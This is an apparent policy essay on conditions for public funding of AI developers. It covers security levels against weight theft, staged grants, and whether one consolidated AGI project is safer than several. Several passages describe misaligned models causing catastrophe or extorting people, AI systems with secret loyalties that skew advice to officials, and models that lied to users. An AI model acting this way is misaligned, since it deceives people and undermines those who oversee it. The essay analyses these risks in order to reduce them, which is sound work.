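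The government then changed the deal in an agreement that Intel (2025) disclosed on 22 August. It agreed to pay Intel a total of $8.87 billion from grants it had already promised but not yet paid, including money for a separate military programme. In return, it received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025).

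According to a second filing by Intel (2025), the company no longer had to meet the milestones, share cash flow or follow workforce rules beyond those the law required. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and the government paid the remaining $5.695 billion at once. Until then, the government could have withheld that money, 72% of the original grant, if Intel fell behind. Intel still faced limits on foreign expansion, joint research and the use of the money, and might still have to repay it.

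Most of the limits that survived were ones Congress had written into the act. Officials had negotiated the milestones themselves, and the office's rules let the department and a recipient amend their agreement if both agreed, as long as they stayed within the statute. A government that considers a security condition essential should therefore put it in legislation, so that a later minister cannot waive it to rescue a company.

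The new deal also gave the government a warrant, a right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business. If the shares are worth much more than $20, selling that business would be expensive for Intel's other shareholders, and the government could impose that loss without proving a breach or recovering any money. An AI funder could take a similar right that took effect if the developer sold control of its model. But a government that owns part of a developer loses money when it punishes that developer, so it may be slower to act.

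Intel was in a strong position because no other American company could take over its role in making advanced chips. A country with a single sovereign AI developer would depend on it in the same way. If the government funds several, it is more believable that it will stop funding one of them, as South Korea did when it expelled Naver for breaking its rule on the origin of weights.

### RAND's five security levels

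A security condition has to specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes each kind by the people, time and money available for one operation.

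| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Requires a second proof of identity at login and records who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Keeps weights on servers only and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses |
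| SL3 | Criminal group or disloyal employee | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider's access | Limits copies of the weights and requires several people to approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave and encrypts weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Stores weights on a fully isolated network and supervises everyone who enters |

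SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data relies on model weights being large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 17 minutes to steal at a billion bytes per second. At 100,000 bytes per second, the theft would take 116 days, leaving much more time for someone to notice. That rate still allows about 25,000 tokens of text per second, which may be plenty for a research team but too little for a popular product. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would disrupt legitimate use.

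The limit does not protect a training method that an employee can explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore set out a parallel scale for research ideas, which relies much more on restricting what each employee knows. They expect most organisations to be able to adopt its first two levels quickly. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and a company might not manage some of these without state help.

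RAND did not estimate what each level would cost a developer, but it expected the cost to rise steeply. It judged SL5 impossible in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and more secure chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 developers could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

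*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outsider's commentary, estimates that the leading developers were at roughly SL3 in 2026. It rates some of Anthropic's measures as closer to SL4, including controls on outgoing data and a rule that only approved programs can run. It also describes how, in April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. A developer can protect its weights very well and still lose control of access in this way.

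According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company could otherwise fall behind. Anthropic recommends security level SL4 for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company should try to do at least what it says everyone ought to do. A subsidy could weaken Anthropic's argument, at least for the companies that receive it, by paying for the security measures that put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

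### What current AI support requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of models above its systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to test them, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the weights and the computers that hold them, whether or not the models were publicly funded. Apertus is below that threshold, and models from SPRIND's teams may be too. Funders could apply the same duties to such models through grant conditions, without a change in the law.

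Some European support encourages openness instead. In 2024 an EU competition gave four start-ups a total of 8 million hours on public supercomputers and expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. This helps other researchers, but there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. The useful safety condition for an open-weight project is a test for dangerous abilities before release. The test should include a version of the model that testers have retrained to stop refusing requests, since anyone could do the same after release.

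SPRIND's judging criteria don't include security or testing for dangerous abilities, although the agency could add both to its contracts. South Korea's AI law imposes its main safety duties on models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A subsidised model could fall well below the Korean threshold and still be useful to someone who stole it.

Britain and the United States have research-security rules that cover much more than AI. Britain's main public research funder expects the organisations it supports to protect sensitive work from foreign interference. A 2021 US presidential memorandum calls for institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a security programme covering cyber defence, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. A grant to an AI developer would need to go further, because these general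 rules do not specify what kind of attacker a model must be protected against or make the next payment depend on an outsider trying and failing to steal it.

Safety conditions are needed for major developers as well as careless start-ups. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, and ranked Mistral last among the leading developers it assessed. Mistral, a French company, is Europe's leading AI developer and so an obvious candidate for support from governments that want a sovereign model.

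### A grant paid in stages

Suppose a government offers €100 million to a company that has built a modest model and wants to train one near the frontier. It could divide the money as follows.

| Payment | The developer receives it when | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million | It signs the contract and appoints a head of security | It gets no grant |
| €25 million | Outside testers fail to steal a dummy copy of the weights | It repairs the weakness and takes the test again |
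| €40 million | It publishes a safety framework that an outside reviewer accepts | It revises the framework before the main training run |
| €20 million | One year after the first release, it has followed the framework and reported serious incidents | The government keeps the money |

As a condition of the second payment, the government could have testers try to steal a worthless file that is the same size as the developer's real weights and protected in the same way. The testers would get $1 million, three months and an ordinary employee's login, which roughly matches the attackers SL3 should stop. Whether they stole the file would be almost as easy to observe as whether a new cleanroom had been built. But a company with a 30% chance of losing the file in any one attempt would pass 70% of the time, so the government should repeat the test before the later payments. A second, independent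 attempt would cut that company's chance of passing both to 49%.

The safety framework would state which abilities would make the model dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. New developers could use existing policies as examples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on protecting model weights in 11 companies' policies. A company could copy these documents without changing what it does, so the reviewer would have to check that the company has the staff and computing time for the promised tests. The government should leave the choice of training methods to the developer, because if every funded company had to use the same safety training, their models might share its faults.

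Incident reports create a harder problem, because a developer that expects to lose money for reporting a theft has a reason to hide it. The government could pay the final instalment to a company that reported an incident promptly and fixed the cause, and punish only concealment. Hiding an incident is then a bad bet if

chance of discovery × penalty for hiding it > cost of reporting it

If reporting would cost the company €5 million in delays and lost customers, and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed €25 million. Withholding the last €20 million would not be enough, so the contract should also allow the government to recover earlier payments.

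A grant is harder to recover from a start-up than from Intel, because Intel has factories and other assets, whereas a start-up may have spent the whole grant on computing. The government could reduce this problem by providing time on a public supercomputer instead of cash, and suspending access as soon as a developer failed a test. The developer would still have the model weights it had already trained, so the contract should specify who may hold them if the project ends or the company fails.

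### Small developers and the cost of security

Security has fixed costs, which are hardest for new companies to meet. If a SPRIND team hired five security engineers at €150,000 a year each, they would cost about €440,000 over the seven months of the first stage, or 15% of the maximum payment. In the third stage, they would cost less than 4% of the maximum. Strict security conditions at the start could therefore eliminate some of the unusual teams that the programme exists to support.

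Most of those teams don't yet have anything a state would make an effort to steal. A government could start them at SL2 and require SL3 or more only when their models approach dangerous abilities. Some security measures are also easier for a small company. Several of RAND's experts wanted fewer than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which would be hard for a large developer but would change little at a start-up with 20 employees.

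Lawmakers have often set lighter requirements for smaller companies instead. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller ones that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must still report critical incidents. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but a stolen model is just as dangerous if its developer has low revenue. A funder can add the cost of security to the grant, which lets it hold small developers to the same requirements without ruining them.

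### Who would write the standard

Established developers could use security rules to keep newcomers out, and Ferguson made the same complaint about their request for an antitrust exemption. These developers are involved in writing the rules. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 of the 32 experts interviewed for RAND's scale worked at frontier AI companies. These people know more than almost anyone about protecting large models, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. The SL5 contributors also include a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency and people from several small security firms.

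The danger is greatest when a standard prescribes expensive methods. The SL5 draft calls for buildings based on American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and for chip buyers to influence manufacturers' designs years in advance. A company with billions of dollars can do this, but a new one can't. A funder could instead specify the attacker that a developer must withstand and let the developer find a cheaper defence. This is less practical for SL5 because no ordinary test can imitate 1,000 specialists working for years. Inspectors would have to rely more on checking which methods the developer used.

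The state could also provide the security itself. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes data centres that the US government would own and run with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories. Officials would begin with small sites that run finished models, then build full-sized ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Intelligence agencies would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter to look for weaknesses. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that invests alone loses ground to its competitors.

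A shared service would answer much of both objections. A start-up could rent protection it could never afford to build, so a standard designed for rich companies would threaten it less. European governments could begin more cheaply, with a common team of testers and a secure section of an existing supercomputing centre. But if several developers kept their weights in one building, a single disloyal administrator could expose all the weights, and a power failure could stop every developer's work at once. The government could also decide who was able to train a frontier model. Using two or three sites with different operators and security suppliers would reduce these risks but give up some of the savings.

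## The opposing proposal: one or a few tightly secured projects

Consolidation would leave only one or a few developers, under close government control, whereas a shared secure site would keep several in business. Supporters of consolidation argue that fewer developers would mean fewer chances of a disaster, and that only a state can guard a frontier model against another state. If they are right, some government spending to keep developers separate makes the world less safe.

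### The main proposals

Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all economically useful mental work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. It specifically asked for long-term contracts with leading AI and cloud companies and priority access to supplies. The government could give these to several competing developers, so the recommendation calls more clearly for speed than for consolidation. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy off course. One difference is that the Manhattan Project did not have to absorb companies with products on sale.

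*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a president might centralise AGI development. Without formally nationalising any company, the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether it could do this without Congress or the courts.

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a much more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He models the project on Intelsat, through which the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founding agreements of 1964 gave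 the United States 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed allied votes worth another 12.5%. Private companies competed to build the satellites. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. The United States had won its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them, and from 1973 new agreements capped its vote at 40%.

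The nine founding members of MacAskill's proposed project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down.

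The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the model or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement is the stronger check because the United States might be able to reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. Outside investors could buy 23% of the shares, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of those shares and the count left them out, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes only the two-thirds vote, so it would need a clause on the founders' agreement to work as MacAskill intends.

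The treaty is also looser than a complete ban. Members could train models with more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the models would not be able to automate AI research. The reasoning, from Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that a project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Several lineages could survive outside such a project, although they would be weaker than its own models. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims people intend.

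American politicians moved closer to public ownership in 2026. In June, President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted the unusual agreement between the two. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), then explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriating the owners, not rescuing them. Adam Thierer opposes both government control and ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), and points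 out that every major technological revolution has prompted similar calls.

If a government took shares in three competing developers, that would not merge their models. But an investor with stakes in competitors can gain when they stop undercutting each other, so the government might be slow to object if one of them retired its base model.

Congress is considering licences and inspections instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Some supporters of consolidation think rules this detailed amount to consolidation, because one authority would decide who may train what. But five licensed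 developers could still keep five base models.

### Racing between companies and with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralisation as having only one project that trains base models, so strict rules for several developers do not count as centralisation. They call the overall answer very unclear, but lean against a single project because of the power it would have.

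Competing developers have a reason to release models quickly and spend less time on safety. A single project would remove much of that pressure, but Hadshar and Davidson think the improvement could be modest. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could also slow separate companies. Competition can also reward safety if developers look for faults in each other's systems and customers prefer models they can trust.

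Critics doubt that customers do much to discipline developers. In 2025 many people moved to more capable models even though those models sometimes lied to them. Davidson accepted this as a modest argument for fewer projects and became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, allowing a longer pause for safety work at a dangerous moment. But China might combine its own developers in response. If consolidation saved the United States six months and China eight, the American lead would shrink by two months. Political leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop when their scientists asked them to.

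A government project might be slow. Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson see this as a benefit because it would leave more time to solve alignment. They also argue that a single project is easier to pause because fewer people have to agree. However, bureaucracy would slow safety research as well as capability research. A government that wants delay could target the delay more precisely by limiting the size of training runs.

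### How many misaligned models does a catastrophe take?

Suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model, and these chances are independent. If one misaligned model is enough for a catastrophe, a single project carries a risk of 10%, and five carry a risk of

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

Suppose each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of producing a misaligned model. If one misaligned model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a catastrophe requires all five to be misaligned, because any sound model would stop the rest, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Supporters of consolidation mostly have the first case in mind, and supporters of diversity the second.

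The truth is probably somewhere between them. Let c be the chance that misaligned models cause a catastrophe even though at least one capable model is sound. If n projects each have a chance p of producing a misaligned model, then

risk = pⁿ + c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ)

The first term is the chance that every model is misaligned. The second is the chance that some are misaligned and some are sound, multiplied by the chance that the sound ones fail to stop the others. With p at 10%, the formula gives these risks:

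| Chance that sound models fail to stop misaligned ones (c) | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 5 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 10% | 11.8% | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Two projects are safer than one whenever c is below 50%, whatever the value of p. More projects are not always better, however. When c is 10%, two or three projects are safer than either one or five, because the second removes most of the chance that every model is misaligned, while each later one mainly adds another chance that some model is. Someone could therefore favor a few projects without being undecided between one and many.

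The formula keeps c the same however many projects there are. This probably makes having more projects look somewhat riskier than it is, since four sound models should be better than one at containing a misaligned model. The formula also assumes that competition doesn't change p. If racing raised each project's chance of misalignment to 15%, two projects with a c of 30% would have a risk of 9.9%, almost the same as a single project with a 10% chance of misalignment.

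Shared causes of misalignment make both extreme results less extreme. If half of each model's risk is shared, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of five models is misaligned falls from 41% to about 26%, and the chance that all five are misaligned rises from 0.001% to about 5%. If c is 10%, two projects would have a risk of about 6% instead of 2.8%. A second project would still be worth having, but assuming full independence would overstate its value.

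### Offence, defence and timing

Supporters of consolidation think c is high, because it is easier to destroy than to protect. Assassins have killed four of the 45 people who have been US president, despite their guards. Someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if an AI designs it in an afternoon. A misaligned model might not need to attack many people if it could extort the few who control something important.

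In other areas defenders have better prospects. Sound models can search software for weaknesses and repair them, which helps if they find the weaknesses before a misaligned model does and companies install the repairs. A misaligned model that needs money or computing power also has to get it from people and machines that other models can monitor. So c may be low for a model that tries to take over gradually and much higher for one that can design a weapon.

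Timing can matter more than either. If one project's AI began to improve itself quickly, it could soon be too far ahead for any other lineage to restrain. Safety would then depend on that project, and the number of sound models would make little difference. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as the summer of 2027. If that forecast is right, trailing lineages offer less protection than the table suggests. But consolidation would probably come too late as well, because a government could hardly merge several of the world's most valuable companies by then. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start.

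Davidson thinks people in this debate underestimate how much a single good developer can do. A careful developer might find a reliable method of alignment and share it, or produce such strong evidence of misalignment that governments make everyone slow down. If five projects exist and two of them solve the problem, the world is probably safer than if one project has a two-in-five chance of solving it. Critics reply that companies protect valuable discoveries, and that a government which forced every company to slow down would itself be centralising control. Davidson expects the good developer's influence to outweigh the bad one's at current levels of capability, but accepts that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end civilisation.

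### A smaller target or a bigger prize?

A thief who wants a frontier model needs to find only one weakly defended developer. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there were three projects, and splitting its effort cut the agency's chance against each to 33%, it would still have a 70% chance of stealing the weights from at least one. The chance against each project would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as secure as one. A single project would also have fewer security systems to maintain and could expect more help from government specialists.

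However, a single project may be much larger than the companies it replaces. Suppose three companies have 100 employees each, and the government replaces them with a project of 1,000 people to win an AI race. If each employee has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of passing secrets to a foreign power, the annual chance of a leak rises from about 3% to about 9.5%. Limiting access to the weights would not prevent such leaks, because most researchers would still need to know something about the project's methods.

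Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, and sooner, when its defences may be unfinished. One objection is that thieves care about what a model can do, regardless of who built it, so at any given level of capability the better-guarded project is safer. Hadshar and Davidson reply that committing all US resources to one project would itself persuade China that AGI was worth stealing. This seems right for a project whose stated purpose is to beat China, but less so for one that a government presents as a safety measure and opens to foreign inspectors.

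Consolidation would probably do more to stop criminals and smaller states from stealing models than to stop China, which has the strongest motive and the skills to attempt a difficult theft. Stopping the less capable thieves would still be a considerable benefit if a stolen model could help a terrorist group build a weapon.

None of this requires a single project if the government can protect several. Hadshar expects that the United States could provide security level SL4, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects. Critics say that security depends on the weakest developer. Hadshar answers that every project only has to be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. This is the best security argument for a few projects, and Nevo's proposed government-run data centres would be one way to act on it. But the figure of two to five is Hadshar's judgement, and skilled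 security staff are scarce. If the government could fully protect only two sites, the case for a third developer would be much weaker.

An international project would involve more people and governments, which could make it harder to secure. One reply, in a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, was that the project could restrict its membership and set security rules for every contractor. Member countries would also have less reason to build or steal a frontier model of their own.

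MacAskill would encrypt the weights so that they could be unlocked only with the consent of two-thirds of the founders, if this proves technically feasible. One suitable method is Shamir's secret sharing. For nine founders, the project could choose a random curve of the form

y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

in which k is the key to the weights, and give each founder one point on it. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore k. Five points reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through all five. (In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.) The weakness comes afterwards, since a model generally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the data centre might copy it then. The shutdown switches guard against the same danger, but a government that had already copied the weights could run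 them elsewhere.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it would give too few people too much power. The project would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It could keep its best model for itself, because no competitor would force it to sell, and it would work very closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could use the project's AI to seize permanent control of the country.

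The group might not have to do so openly. Hadshar and Davidson worry about secret loyalties, hidden tendencies in an AI system to favour the people who built it. Suppose every ministry uses the same model, and it gives slightly worse advice to officials who are investigating the president. Diversity would protect against this deliberate flaw, as it does against accidental ones, because an official could put the same question to two developers' models and notice the difference. With a single lineage, investigators would have to find the loyalty by examining the model itself, which is much harder.

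A well-designed project would have limits on its powers, outside scrutiny and a duty to sell access. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these would last, because the people bound by the rules would also control the most powerful technology in the country. A monopoly could change its policy and withhold its best products without losing customers to competitors. An international project could be harder to subvert because each member would insist on safeguards against the others. This is MacAskill's main reason for preferring one to a purely American project.

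The strongest reply is that who controls an AI matters only if people control it, so someone who thinks misalignment is likely may accept a dangerous concentration of human power to reduce that risk. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and they had not modelled how that danger compares with concentrated power. A reader who puts the chance at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still want a single project. But that reader would also have to believe that the project would make misalignment less likely, which is doubtful if it provoked a faster race with China.

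Having separate companies may not keep power dispersed either. Some people think a single winner is inevitable because training costs keep rising or because the first developer with self-improving AI will leave the rest behind. Hadshar and Davidson reply that two developers can survive rising costs if total revenue is more than twice the cost of developing one model, since each could earn enough with half the market. To limit a runaway leader, they suggest outside oversight, cheap access to models nearly as good as the leader's best, or requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. Like court-ordered licensing, forced sales would disperse power but could reduce the number of model lineages.

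### One base model and many companies

The hybrid proposal tries to combine a single project's control over dangerous training with market competition. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that would do only base training and safety testing, then share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. A more detailed version would let the project do some post-training to test for dangers and assist its own research, but would bar it from selling products or lobbying politicians. More than five companies would serve the public.

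This would leave commercial power less concentrated than an ordinary monopoly would, and it would end the race within the West to train larger base models. But it would do little for model diversity. However many companies competed, the effective number of lineages would be 1, because all their products would start from the same weights. Those products could inherit the same hidden flaws and pass new ones to each other.

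The race could also move to later training, which Cursor says already took most of the computing power behind Composer 2. A government could limit post-training too, but companies would then have less room to make their models different.

A single project might also reduce the variety of research. For decades, public money for fusion power went largely to tokamaks, doughnut-shaped reactors that confine hot gas with magnets. Some people think this left other promising designs underfunded. Others attribute fusion's slow progress to magnets and computers that were not yet good enough. If a single AI project chose one architecture early, it could be similarly unclear whether the methods it never tried would have worked better.

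The hybrid would be safer if the project trained two base models with separate data and no common teacher model, and let companies choose between them. The companies might all choose the better one, so the government would have to reserve some use for the other, much as it would when buying from two suppliers. The government would also have to pay for both models, but this would still cost less than having five companies each train their own.

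### What would make a single project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single government project is a good idea, but proposes seven safety features in case one happens. The first is a system for getting bad news to those in charge. Technical staff would report on the model at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever its effective computing power had grown by a set amount or it showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent reports could use a channel like CRITIC, an American system for warning the president and other senior officials of threats, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Employees who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

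Staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and each new stage of development would require positive evidence that it was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. The project would also have a division to follow foreign AI programmes and prepare for crises, research on how to verify international agreements, and a plan for how much research it may hand over to AI.

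Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to keep checking how hard alignment is and to be willing to abandon the race if it looks too hard. This is the most valuable of the recommendations and probably the hardest to follow. The engineers, auditors and board would all belong to an organisation whose purpose was to build AGI first, and no outside developer could show that the work could be done more carefully. Congress could help by giving board members long fixed terms and their own technical staff, but they would still need a way to test the model without relying on other versions of it.

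The seven features do not include a second base model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to alignment, because nobody knows which will work, and would let teams merge if one approach looked especially promising. That would preserve some variety in safety methods, but the teams would presumably all be trying to align the same model.

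## Competing teams inside one programme: Los Alamos and Livermore

A single project can still pursue more than one design. The US nuclear weapons programme, the usual model for consolidation, developed rival designs side by side during the Second World War and has had two competing laboratories since 1952. One government funded both the wartime designs and the laboratories, and could have ended any of them. The programme's official histories are therefore the best available evidence on how much diversity can survive inside one project.

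### Several routes to the first bomb

The Manhattan Project needed either uranium rich in the rare isotope uranium-235 or plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. In 1942 nobody knew which production method would work. Officials initially backed five methods, each likely to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production, as Scherer (2011) recounts in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The favourites changed several times. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two most promising methods, and a planner choosing a single method then might well have chosen it. But it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. They eventually combined the other favourite, gaseous diffusion, with a third method, electromagnetic separation, to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

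The Los Alamos laboratory also studied two ways to set off a bomb. A gun design fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. An implosion design uses explosives to squeeze a ball of the material from all sides. The gun looked so simple that William Parsons, who was in charge of this work, gave implosion low priority, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*. Seth Neddermeyer kept testing implosion in relative obscurity. In late 1943 a visiting mathematician, John von Neumann, argued that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical and need less plutonium. This persuaded the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, who assigned Parsons's deputy to perfect implosion.

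In the summer of 1944 the project came to depend on this backup. Measurements confirmed that plutonium from a reactor contained plutonium-240, an isotope whose stray neutrons would start the chain reaction too early. The two pieces in a gun would melt before they came together. The project abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July. The first reactor at the government's plutonium plant in Hanford was almost complete and another was half built, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Without implosion, their plutonium would have been useless for the war. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that month, and its scientists tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945.

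This kind of diversity did not require a rival laboratory. Because one director controlled both designs, he could move people between them quickly. But the same management had nearly neglected the backup, and its priority changed only because of a visitor. The flaw in the gun design was also unusually clear, since anyone could check the measurements. Managers whose only AI model showed ambiguous signs of misalignment could explain the evidence away much more easily.

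### What another team is worth

Suppose the final cost of an approach is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 3 units, and that early work reveals the cost before the main spending begins. If a project explores n independent approaches and continues with the cheapest, its expected cost is

1 + 2 / (n + 1)

This gives 2 units for one approach, 1.67 for two and 1.5 for three. The second team saves 0.33 units, the third 0.17 and the fourth 0.10. If the early work costs 0.2 units per team, the total is lowest with two teams. If every approach meets the same obstacle and costs the same, extra teams save nothing.

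The economist Richard Nelson gave a fuller example in 1961, which Scherer reworked. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. Nelson compared different numbers of prototypes built at the same time. Scherer pointed out that the Air Force could also build them one after another, stopping at the first good one.

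| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

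Building three at once is best when saving a month is worth $1 million. If a month is worth less than about $500,000, building them one after another is better. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel work when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

AI research often meets these conditions, because a team can try an idea on a small model before paying for a large one. However, some kinds of misalignment may appear only in large models, in which case tests on a small one would be misleading. Nelson's calculation also assumes that the buyer keeps one design and drops the others, whereas the safety argument for diversity requires at least two finished models in use at the same time, so that one can check the other. His economic argument is therefore stronger for funding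 several teams at the start of a project than for keeping a permanent rival.

### The argument over a second laboratory

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller wanted Los Alamos to work much harder on a hydrogen bomb. He offered to stay there if he could run a separate hydrogen bomb division, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, replied that most of his scientists would rather Teller remained in Chicago than have the laboratory rearranged to suit him. Teller left, partly because he felt he could not "decently argue for a second laboratory" as an employee of the first. To set up a rival team inside Los Alamos, he would have needed approval from the managers it was meant to challenge.

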